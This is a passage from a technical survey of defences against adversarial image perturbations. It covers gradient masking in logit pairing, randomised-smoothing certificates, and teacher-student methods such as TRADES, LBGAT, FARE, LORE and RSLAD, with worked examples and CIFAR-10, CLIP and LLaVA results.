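| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, the same with adversarial logit pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |

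Logit squeezing offered almost no protection on CIFAR-10, although the default attack made it look more robust than training on adversarial images. Adversarial logit pairing seems to add some robustness to adversarial training, but far less than the original paper claimed. Each test used 1,000 images, so the 0.2-point difference on Tiny ImageNet is two images, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues are unsure whether even the larger gains are real.

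### How a loss can hide errors from an attack

Both re-evaluations found that logit pairing can make the loss around an image bumpy, so a gradient attack gets stuck. To illustrate, suppose a model has a single input, and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1 gives a margin of 1 − 1.5δ. The margin is the correct class's lead, so the model makes an error wherever it is negative. An attack that follows the gradient from δ = 0 moves steadily to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.5, and finds the error.

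Adding a small ripple makes the margin 1 − 1.5δ + 0.1 sin(40δ), which reverses the slope at δ = 0. The attack therefore moves slightly the wrong way and gets stuck near δ = −0.03, where the margin has only fallen to 0.95. The model still makes an error at δ = 1, where the margin is about −0.43. An attack that starts at δ = 0.8 finds an error immediately, which is why random restarts are so effective against such models.

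Training can produce ripples like this because the loss depends only on the perturbed images that the training attack finds. A model can lower a consistency loss either by giving similar outputs throughout the perturbation set or by making the attack stop at a harmless image, and the loss alone does not distinguish between the two. Catastrophic overfitting under one-step attacks is a similar failure.

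Running one attack for longer does not always reveal that robustness has been overestimated. For TRADES, increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy Zhang and colleagues measured only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but the stronger attack that Uesato and colleagues used lowered it to 52.58%. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) also examines this problem. Adding one attack that does not use the model's gradients is not enough either. On MNIST, such an attack left the logit squeezing model with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with restarts reduced it to 5.0%.

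A credible evaluation of a consistency loss therefore needs:

- attacks with many starting points and varied settings, continued until further searching no longer lowers accuracy;
- several types of attack with different objectives, with AutoAttack as a minimum;
- results for attacks that accept any wrong class, because resisting only targeted attacks is easier;
- clean accuracy and the rule for choosing the checkpoint, alongside robust accuracy;
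- the trained model itself, so that other researchers can test it.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Even the best attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. It turns an ordinary network into a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, lets the network classify each noisy copy and returns the most common class. Suppose this class wins a share p of the votes, and the noise has standard deviation σ. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

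R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. R is the certified radius. The formula follows from how far a perturbation can shift the votes. Moving the input by a distance r can lower the winning share at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and the guarantee ends at 0.64.

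The true share p is unknown, so the standard procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies and calculates a lower limit for p that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001. If the votes are too close, it gives no answer. The number of copies also limits the radius, because the lower limit stays below 1 even when every copy gets the same label.

| Share of votes | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
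| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| All 100,000 copies agree | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

More noise increases the radius for a given share of votes, but it also makes images harder to recognise. If raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers the share from 0.99 to 0.6, the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.25. If the correct class loses the vote, the smoothed classifier misclassifies even the unperturbed image. The noise level controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified robustness, much as the consistency weight does in TRADES.

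Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, improve the vote by training the network to give similar outputs for different noisy copies of an image. Their loss is

average over δ of [ L(F(x + δ), y) + λ · L(F(x + δ), F̂(x)) ]

where F(x + δ) is the output for one noisy copy and F̂(x) is the average output over the noise. Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate it, and the method needs no attack during training. Stability training, by contrast, compares each noisy output with the output for the clean image. The smoothed classifier votes only on noisy copies, so the network has no need to perform well on the clean image itself.

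An invented two-class example shows why consistency matters more than confidence here. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy. Network B gives it 0.95 on 70% of the copies and 0.1 on the rest, for a higher average of 0.695. But A votes for the correct class on every copy and has a certified radius of 1.91 at σ = 0.5, while B does so on only 70% of the copies and has a radius of 0.26. Jeong and Shin found that their loss produced lower but more consistent confidence than other training methods. As with TRADES, the consistency term also rewards stable mistakes, which in this case means a unanimous vote for the wrong class.

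On CIFAR-10, adding the consistency loss to the strongest existing method raised the average certified radius from 0.785 to 0.799. The larger practical benefit was speed. One network trained with simple noise and the consistency loss was more robust than networks from competing methods and trained 2.7 times faster. The average counts a misclassified image as a radius of zero, so it mixes clean accuracy with robustness. A classifier that is right on 80% of images, with a mean radius of 1.0 on those images, scores about the same as one that is right on 60% with a mean radius of 1.33.

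Certified radii are hard to compare with the robust accuracies above because they measure Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. A radius of 0.8 covers such a change only up to about 3.7/255 per value. Certifying the full 8/255 would require the correct class to get about 96% of the votes at σ = 1 and 99.98% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would not be enough.

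## Teachers trained on clean inputs

TRADES takes its targets from the same network it is training to resist attacks, which usually makes more mistakes on clean images than an ordinary network. A separate teacher network trained only on clean images can supply more accurate targets. The teacher processes the clean input, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output from the perturbed input.

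The teacher is usually not robust. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, report that a WideResNet trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 95.80% of clean test images correctly and none under attack. This weakness does not pass to the student, because the teacher receives only clean images. The teacher's output for a clean image x is a fixed list of numbers, much like a label.

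Suppose the student's output for every x′ in the perturbation set is within a distance r of the teacher's output for x. The set includes x itself, so the student's clean output is also within r of the teacher's. Any two of the student's outputs on the set are at most 2r apart. A small r is hard to achieve, but it keeps the student's clean predictions close to the teacher's and makes its outputs nearly invariant to the perturbations.

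The teacher's output also contains more information than a label, for instance that a particular dog looks rather like a cat. Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, tested whether this is enough on its own. Their student f never uses the true labels, only a frozen standard teacher g:

β [ D(f(x), g(x)) + D(f(x′), g(x)) ] + D(f(x), f(x′))

The preferred version uses the squared distance between logits as D. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 86.33% clean accuracy and 50.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.09% and 50.26% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it reached 62.25% and 24.20%, compared with 57.23% and 23.83%. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because β was tuned for it while the other methods used published weights. Still, the results show that a fragile teacher's outputs can replace labels in robust training.

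### LBGAT: a teacher that adapts

Cui and colleagues first used a frozen teacher and trained the student only to match its logits. They suspected that the logits of a fixed teacher might not be the best ones for a robust network to copy, so they went on to train the two together. Their method, LBGAT, has the loss

‖f(x′) − g(x)‖² + L(g(x), y)

where f(x′) and g(x) are the logits of the student and the teacher. Gradients from the first term flow into both networks, and nothing is frozen. The label appears only in the teacher's classification loss. If the correct class has a logit of 10 in the teacher and 4 in the student, a frozen teacher requires the student to climb all the way to 10. In LBGAT they can meet at 7, say, if that still lets the teacher classify the image correctly.

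The table gives accuracy for a WideResNet student, with robust accuracy under a 20-step attack at 0.031, just below 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| Frozen teacher | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| Teacher trained alongside (LBGAT) | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

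Both the frozen teacher and the adapting one improved accuracy on clean and attacked images. The frozen teacher was better for clean images and the adapting one for attacked images, but the frozen teacher was also larger. It combined two large networks, while LBGAT's adapting teacher was a ResNet-18.

When robustness is measured with AutoAttack, LBGAT's benefit is mostly in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a variant of LBGAT built on the TRADES code, with the TRADES penalty set to zero, reached 70.03% clean and 27.05% robust accuracy, compared with 56.50% and 26.87% for TRADES. On CIFAR-10, the variant reached 88.22% and 52.86%, compared with 84.92% and 52.64% for TRADES.

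Adding a label loss to the student's training lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.55% to 55.50% under the 20-step attack. Sharing most of the weights between teacher and student lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 5.1 points on clean inputs and 3.0 points under AutoAttack, which fits the view that a single network struggles to handle both clean and perturbed inputs.

### ARREST: matching features

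Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, use a frozen teacher and match features instead of logits. Their method, ARREST, works as follows:

1. Train a network on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze one copy as the teacher, and use another as the student's starting point.
3. Train the student on adversarial examples for 20 epochs with the loss L(f(x′), y) + λ d(h(x′), h₀(x)).
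4. During the first ten of these epochs, check how far the student's features for each clean image have moved from the teacher's. If they have moved beyond a threshold, replace the adversarial example with an image containing random noise.

Here h and h₀ are the features of the student and teacher near the end of the network, d is essentially the cosine distance, and λ is 50. Suzuki and colleagues call the fourth step noisy replay. When they used the clean image instead of a noisy one, robust accuracy did not improve.

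The next table shows what each part contributes for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The last column compares the student's and teacher's features on clean test images, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from random weights | 87.14% | 44.04% | 0.255 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning of the standard network | 87.54% | 48.74% | 0.753 |
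| With feature matching | 88.52% | 50.20% | 0.894 |
| With noisy replay | 88.94% | 48.63% | 0.764 |
| With both (ARREST) | 90.24% | 50.20% | 0.901 |

The consistency loss raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.5 points. Matching logits instead of features gave 87.45% clean accuracy and 49.62% robust accuracy, so the choice to match features mattered here.

Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from fine-tuning a standard network, and some of that may be an effect of short training. Early stopping improved Tack and colleagues' WideResNet by 5.6 points under plain adversarial training. The 44.04% in the table appears to come from the end of training, so stopping earlier might have closed the gap. Short training explains the improvement in clean accuracy less easily.

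ARREST and LBGAT mainly strike different balances between clean and robust accuracy. In Suzuki and colleagues' comparison, LBGAT had 88.22% clean and 52.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ARREST's clean accuracy was 2.0 points higher and its robust accuracy 2.0 points lower. On CIFAR-100, ARREST had 73.05% clean and 24.32% robust accuracy, and LBGAT had 70.25% and 26.73%.

### Adversarial Concurrent Training: teaching in both directions

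In *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020) train a robust network G and a standard network F, each of which acts as the other's teacher:

loss for G = (1 − α) L(G(x′), y) + α KL(F(x), G(x′))

loss for F = (1 − α) L(F(x), y) + α KL(G(x′), F(x))

Both networks are trained, and each loss updates only its own network. The attack searches for the x′ that maximises G's loss, which includes the disagreement between the two networks. After training, the developer keeps G and discards F.

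The weight α shows how much the two networks influence each other. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under a 20-step attack:

| α | F, clean | F, robust | G, clean | G, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.29% | 3.57% | 85.94% | 48.93% |
| 0.5 | 94.88% | 2.90% | 86.33% | 50.62% |
| 0.9 | 90.12% | 10.85% | 84.87% | 55.12% |
| 1.0 | 10.00% | 0.00% | 10.00% | 0.00% |

At α = 1, neither loss uses the labels, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing, as expected from collapse. A constant classifier would keep 10% accuracy under attack, so the outputs probably still varied slightly. At α = 0.9, the standard network lost about five points of clean accuracy and became a little more robust, although it never trained on adversarial examples.

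With this weight, a ResNet-18 reached 84.33% clean accuracy and 53.62% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack in the main comparison, compared with 83.49% and 52.12% for TRADES. With a WideResNet, the method's robust accuracy was slightly lower than that of TRADES, at 50.44% compared with 50.63%. On ImageNet, with a bound of 2/255, the method reached 68.20% clean and 44.29% robust accuracy, compared with 65.70% and 42.36% for plain adversarial training. Arani and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

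All these CIFAR-10 results are well below the best in Bunzel's comparison. They matter now mainly because they established an idea that later work applied to much larger teachers.

### FARE: a robust copy of CLIP

CLIP is an image-text model with two encoders, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. Training on 400 million image-text pairs gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. To classify an image, a developer embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" for each class and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the classes. Systems such as LLaVA also feed CLIP's image embeddings into a language model, so an attack on CLIP's image encoder affects them too.

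TeCoA, an earlier defence, trains the image encoder adversarially with ImageNet labels. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) see two problems with it. The loss involves only ImageNet's class texts, so an image's similarity to any other text can shift. The loss also uses only cosine similarity, which does not depend on the length of an embedding. LLaVA uses the length, so arbitrary changes to it can disrupt the language model.

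Their method, FARE, avoids both problems by leaving out texts and labels. Let φ₀ be the original image encoder and φ the copy that the developer fine-tunes. The copy should satisfy two conditions:

- φ(x) stays close to φ₀(x), so that everything built on CLIP continues to work;
- φ(x′) stays close to φ(x), so that an attack has little effect.

By the argument at the start of this section, one condition is enough for both. If φ(x′) is close to φ₀(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set, the clean embedding is close to the original and the perturbed embeddings are close to one another. The loss is therefore

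max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

PGD approximates the maximum. The encoder φ₀ stays frozen, so the loss cannot fall to zero by giving every image the same embedding.

### Why close embeddings keep their similarities

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in the embedding can change its similarity to a text only slightly. Let u be the original embedding, v the new one and t any text embedding. Then

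|cos(v, t) − cos(u, t)| ≤ 2‖v − u‖ / ‖u‖

and the same holds with ‖v‖ in the denominator. The proof takes two short steps. Cosine similarity depends only on directions, so the left side is at most the distance between u and v after rescaling both to length 1. That distance has two sources, the gap between u and v and the difference between their lengths. After division by ‖u‖, each contributes at most ‖v − u‖ / ‖u‖.

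Suppose the original embedding is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the new one is (6.8, 7.4), a distance of 1 from the original. The text embedding for "cat" points along (0, 1) and the text embedding for "dog" points along (1, 0).

| | Original | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "cat" | 0.800 | 0.736 | −0.064 |
| Similarity to "dog" | 0.600 | 0.677 | +0.077 |

Both changes are well within the limit of 0.2, and "cat" still has the higher similarity. But the theorem did not guarantee this, because one similarity could have fallen by 0.2 while the other rose by 0.2. To protect a lead of 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.1, which here requires a distance below 0.5. The same calculation applies to the embedding of an attacked image, since the FARE loss also compares that embedding with the original clean one.

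### What FARE achieves

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet images for two epochs, which took about 0.2% of the computation used in CLIP's original training. They tested it on 13 other datasets with the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy for models trained at each of two perturbation bounds.

| Encoder | Training bound | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
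|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at both bounds. Its robust accuracy was sometimes higher than TeCoA's and sometimes lower. Its half-point lead at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is no better than chance. TeCoA's predictions were also near chance, but more of them changed under attack. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy is 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

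Average clean accuracy also hides large losses on individual datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE trained on perturbations of up to 2/255, and to 18.3% with perturbations of up to 4/255.

The new encoder is practical because it fits into existing systems without retraining them. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA at 4/255 to make it output a sentence they chose. The attack always succeeded with the original CLIP encoder and never with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. LLaVA's captions for clean photographs scored 115.5 with the original encoder, 102.4 with this FARE encoder and 88.3 with the corresponding TeCoA encoder.

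### LORE: closeness as a constraint

Clean embeddings would not move if the FARE loss reached zero, but in practice it does not, and training settles on a compromise between clean and perturbed inputs. In the model with a single weight w from the discussion of collapse, the original weight is 2 and the clean input is 1, so the target is 2. The only perturbed version of the input is 2. FARE penalises the larger of the two errors, |w − 2| for the clean input and |2w − 2| for the perturbed one. Training ends at w = 4/3, where both errors are 2/3 and the clean output has dropped from 2 to 4/3.

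Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, observed this in CLIP. Clean accuracy fell sharply early in FARE training, especially at bounds of 8/255 and above. They keep the FARE loss but add a limit on how far clean embeddings may move:

minimise the average of max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖², subject to ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖²

ρ limits how far the clean embedding may move relative to its original length. With ρ = 0.01, an embedding of length 10 may move a distance of up to 1. By the theorem above, its similarity to any text can then change by at most 2√ρ, or 0.2. With ρ = 0.1, which they also used, the limit is 0.63, a weak guarantee.

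Gradient descent cannot enforce a constraint directly, so LORE uses a Lagrangian. It adds the amount by which the constraint is broken to the loss, multiplied by a number λ(x) that also changes during training:

‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖² + λ(x) ( ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² − ρ‖φ₀(x)‖² )

1. Find x′ with PGD.
2. Update the encoder for several steps to lower this total, with λ held constant.
3. Update λ for one step in the opposite direction, to raise the total. This increases λ where the clean embedding has moved too far and reduces it where there is room to spare.

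In the one-weight model, ρ = 0.01 allows a squared clean error of 0.04. At λ = 8, the encoder settles at w = 1.67, where the squared clean error is 0.11. This is above the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 16, the encoder settles at w = 1.8, where the error equals the limit. The clean output is 1.8 instead of 1.33, but the perturbed output is 3.6, which is further from its target than under FARE.

LORE uses a small network to choose a λ for each image from its original embedding. This worked better than a single fixed λ for all images, which would be an ordinary consistency weight.

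The averages below are for CLIP's smaller ViT-B/32 encoder on 13 zero-shot datasets, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table. Each cell gives FARE first, then LORE.

| Training bound | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% → 60.5% | 35.6% → 38.7% | 1.8% → 3.0% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% → 57.0% | 39.4% → 42.5% | 9.4% → 10.8% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% → 50.2% | 37.2% → 42.2% | 18.2% → 22.5% |

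The original encoder has 64.0% clean accuracy. LORE improved on FARE everywhere in this table, and its lead in clean accuracy grew with the training bound. Khodabandeh and colleagues found the same pattern with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. For a small version trained at 8/255, LORE raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 55.1% to 75.1% and accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 30.0% to 36.8%. When the same encoder was trained at 4/255, LORE raised clean accuracy by 8.1 points but was slightly less robust at that bound (30.3% against 30.7%).

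Based on the toy model, LORE should lose robustness in exchange for clean accuracy, but it usually gained both. Khodabandeh and colleagues argue that early FARE training damages the encoder and leads it to a poor solution, and that LORE's constraint prevents this. If they are right, part of FARE's loss of accuracy came from its training procedure and wasn't necessary for robustness.

### Outside tests and later methods

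Other groups confirm that FARE preserves clean accuracy well but find it much less robust than some competitors. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), FARE had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared, but under a 100-step attack at 1/255 its zero-shot accuracy was 15.9 and 17.5 points lower than that of two versions of the paper's own method.

*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested the methods at 4/255. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, FARE trained at 4/255 had 41.01% clean accuracy and TeCoA 27.78%, but under attack their accuracy fell to 0.62% and 3.88%. FARE's accuracy under attack was also close to zero when classifying aircraft models.

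Both papers fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, which may explain some of the difference. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained FARE on the full ImageNet and measured 6.4% on the same flowers at the same bound, using a stronger attack. FARE needs no labels, so a developer can train it on any images, but the choice of images seems to matter. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies the FARE loss to encoders for world models, which predict how an environment will change. It found that training on images from the task itself, instead of a general collection such as ImageNet, was important.

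Newer methods tend to combine FARE's target with another source of information. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains FARE-style and TeCoA-style encoders together and aligns their embeddings, so the result draws on both images and texts. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attacks web images together with their captions and adds penalties on changes in logits and features. It measured a clean average of 59.45% for FARE on 14 datasets, against 62.03% for the original CLIP.

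### What the student inherits

A student that copies a clean teacher may also copy its mistakes. The FARE loss can't correct them, and in LBGAT the labels reach the student only through the teacher. This is probably a minor problem on CIFAR-10, because the targets come from the teacher's own training images, on which ordinary networks usually make almost no mistakes. Even on clean test images, the standard WideResNet that Cui and colleagues used as a baseline misclassified only 4.2%, compared with 11.8% for their robust student.

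The problem is more serious for CLIP, which was never trained on the classes in question. On clean ImageNet images, the original encoder scored 74.9% and FARE trained at 2/255 scored 74.2%, while TeCoA, which used the labels, scored 80.2%. Under attack at 4/255, TeCoA scored 37.3% and FARE scored 16.6%. On the other 13 datasets, TeCoA's clean accuracy was seven points lower than FARE's, so using the labels improved accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it elsewhere. Khodabandeh and colleagues likewise list LORE's dependence on a good pretrained model as a limitation.

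A second objection is that some of the teacher's features cannot be made robust, so training the student to match them under perturbation is wasted effort. Suppose the teacher outputs +1 when a faint texture has strength 0.02 and −1 when it has strength −0.02. An attacker who can change the strength by 0.03 can bring both images to 0. The student then receives identical inputs with opposite targets, and its best output under squared error is 0 for both. Training cannot bring the loss to zero, and trying to reduce it may distort features that could have been robust.

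Several results fit this objection. LBGAT's adapting teacher produced more robust students than the frozen one, though the teachers also differed in size. In Adversarial Concurrent Training, the standard network lost clean accuracy as its student became more robust, as one would expect if it was losing features the student could not match. Letting a model's features differ more from the clean features also raised robust accuracy in both ARREST and LORE, but lowered clean accuracy.

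Despite this objection, a clean teacher does not necessarily make a student less robust overall. Cui and colleagues' frozen teacher improved robust accuracy over plain adversarial training by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. Feature matching in ARREST raised it by 1.5 points over fine-tuning alone, and LORE usually beat FARE while staying closer to the original embedding. The unsuitable features seem to limit how much a clean teacher can help. Developers who want more robustness can let the teacher adapt, relax the constraint, or add a second teacher that is already robust.

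## Teachers that are themselves robust

An adversarially trained teacher relies much less on the faint features that a student cannot reproduce under attack, so its outputs should be easier to match. Adversarial distillation trains a student on adversarial examples to match the outputs of a robust teacher. Developers use it mainly for compression, because small networks gain much less robustness from adversarial training than large ones do.

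### ARD and RSLAD

ARD, from 2020, attacks the student in the usual way but takes the training target from the teacher. With a student f and a frozen robust teacher g, each step works as follows:

1. Find the x′ in the perturbation set that maximises L(f(x′), y).
2. Update the student to lower KL(g(x), f(x′)).

The second step can also include a classification loss on the clean image. RSLAD (2021) uses KL(g(x), f(x′)) for the attack too, so it needs no labels. In both methods the teacher processes only the clean image, as in FARE.

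A later method, AdaAD, uses the teacher's output on the perturbed image, g(x′), in both steps. The attack then has to compute gradients through the teacher, which is slow. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung measured 17.8 passes through CIFAR-10 per hour for ARD and 1.2 for AdaAD. IGDM, an extension of AdaAD, also penalises the student when a perturbation changes its output differently from the teacher's.

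### What soft labels add

A hard label gives one class a probability of 1, while a teacher's soft label spreads the probability over several classes. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat is hard to recognise, and both teacher and student give it probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and horse. The gradient for the logits is the student's output minus the target, so with the soft label it is zero. With the hard label it is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and training continues to raise the cat logit. If the image contains too little robust evidence of a cat, the student can become more certain only by memorising details of that image.

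Lee and Chung tested the effect by mixing the true label into the outputs of a good teacher. They measured adversarial variance, which is how much predictions under attack differ between students trained on different parts of the data. The variance rose steadily with the share of the true label, and robust overfitting was worse in students with higher variance.

Even on the attacked training images where they were least certain, two of the teachers gave the correct class the highest probability more than 94% of the time. This matters because uncertain targets could be a problem if they were often wrong.

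With a suitable teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with RSLAD reached 52.21% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.46% for TRADES and 40.85% for plain adversarial training. All three were measured at the end of training, which favours RSLAD because the other two methods lose more accuracy in the late epochs. Tack and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 49.32% with TRADES at its best checkpoint, so RSLAD's advantage over TRADES is probably closer to three points.

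### One clean teacher and one robust teacher

A robust teacher makes more mistakes on clean images than an ordinary network, so several methods add a clean teacher c to the robust teacher r. MTARD uses the loss

α KL(f(x), c(x)) + (1 − α) KL(f(x′), r(x′))

The clean teacher supplies the target for the clean image, and the robust teacher supplies the target for the perturbed image. These targets can conflict. If the clean teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the robust teacher gives it 0.6, a student that matches both cannot be invariant to the perturbation. MTARD adjusts the balance between the two loss terms during training.

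In 2025, Lu, Pang and colleagues, in *CIARD*, added a third term:

α KL(f(x), c(x)) + β KL(f(x′), r(x′)) − λ KL(f(x′), c(x′))

The minus sign pushes the student away from the clean teacher's output on the perturbed image. The term applies only to images that the clean teacher misclassifies under attack, and it divides the logits by 4 first to make the probabilities less extreme.

The third term pushes the student away from the clean teacher's wrong answer, but not necessarily towards the right one. Suppose that for an attacked image of a cat, the clean teacher outputs probabilities of 0.05 for "cat", 0.94 for "dog" and 0.01 for "horse". Ignoring the division by 4, the distance is 0.06 for a student that puts all its probability on "dog", 3.0 for one that puts it all on "cat" and 4.6 for one that puts it all on "horse". The third term therefore favours "horse", the class with the lowest probability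 under the clean teacher, and the robust teacher has to correct this.

CIARD also retrains the robust teacher. Lu and colleagues found that the teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples fell as the student improved. They therefore freeze the teacher for the first 50 of 300 epochs, then train it on those examples with the true labels.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. ABSLD is a later method with one teacher, and B-MTARD is a later version of MTARD.

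| Method | Teachers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | robust | 83.43% | 57.03% |
| ABSLD | robust | 82.50% | 58.47% |
| MTARD | clean and robust | 89.26% | 57.84% |
| B-MTARD | clean and robust | 89.09% | 58.79% |
| CIARD | clean and robust | 89.51% | 59.10% |

Clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher with MTARD than with ARD, and 6.1 points higher with CIARD, so most of the gain comes from having a clean teacher at all. The differences under attack are small, and the one-step attack is too weak to show which method is more robust.

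Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, provide AutoAttack results for a different pair of teachers. The information bottleneck is the principle that a network's internal representation should keep what helps to predict the label and discard the rest of the input. The amounts of information involved are hard to compute, so an earlier method, IBD, approximates them with a robust teacher's soft labels and internal features. Takahashi and colleagues add a clean teacher. The loss for their first version, Double Distillation, is

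(1 − α) L(f(x), c(x)) + α L(f(x′), r(x′)) + β Σ a_ij ‖r_i(x′) − f_j(x′)‖²

where r_i and f_j are features from layer i of the robust teacher and layer j of the student, after a transformation that makes them comparable. The weights a_ij, which training also adjusts, determine which layers to match. Their second version, Joint Distillation, also matches the clean teacher's features on clean images.

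The balance between the teachers is fixed at α = 0.9. In the cat example, a student that gave the same output for x and x′ would minimise the first two terms by outputting 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.64, which is much closer to the robust teacher's target of 0.6 than to the other teacher's 0.99. With equal weights, it would output about 0.80.

The students in the next table are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

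| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, robust teacher only | 83.25% | 51.81% |
| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |

The clean teacher raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Differences of 0.1 points under AutoAttack mean little, since Lee and Chung's repeated runs with a ResNet-18 had standard deviations of up to about 0.6 points. In a second training setup, the clean teacher again raised clean accuracy by about 0.8 points, but robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

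The low weight on the clean teacher is probably part of the reason MTARD gained much more clean accuracy. Student size also matters. When Takahashi and colleagues used students with less than a quarter of the teacher's parameters, robust accuracy fell faster with two teachers than with one.

### When a more robust teacher gives a less robust student

Lee and Chung tested whether more robust teachers produce more robust students, using 15 publicly available robust teachers and six distillation methods. The student was always a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows four teachers, named after researchers who developed them, with RSLAD as the distillation method.

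| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's fall from its peak under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |
| Rebuffi | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| Gowal | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| Chen | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |

The least robust of these teachers gave the most robust student. Students trained with the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers did worse than the same network trained with TRADES and no teacher.

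Teacher size alone cannot explain why some teachers produce less robust students than others. An earlier explanation was that a small student cannot follow a much larger teacher, but four of the 15 teachers share one architecture, WRN-28-10 (a WideResNet with 28 layers), and their students' average robust accuracy over the six methods still ranged from 41.8% to 48.5%.

### Transferable adversarial examples

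Lee and Chung noticed that the unsuccessful teachers remained very confident on the student's adversarial examples. They call an example transferable if the student's attack also has a substantial effect on the teacher. Let δ_S be the perturbation that attacks the student and δ_T the one that attacks the teacher. The example is transferable if

KL(g(x + δ_S), g(x)) ≥ KL(g(x + δ_S), g(x + δ_T))

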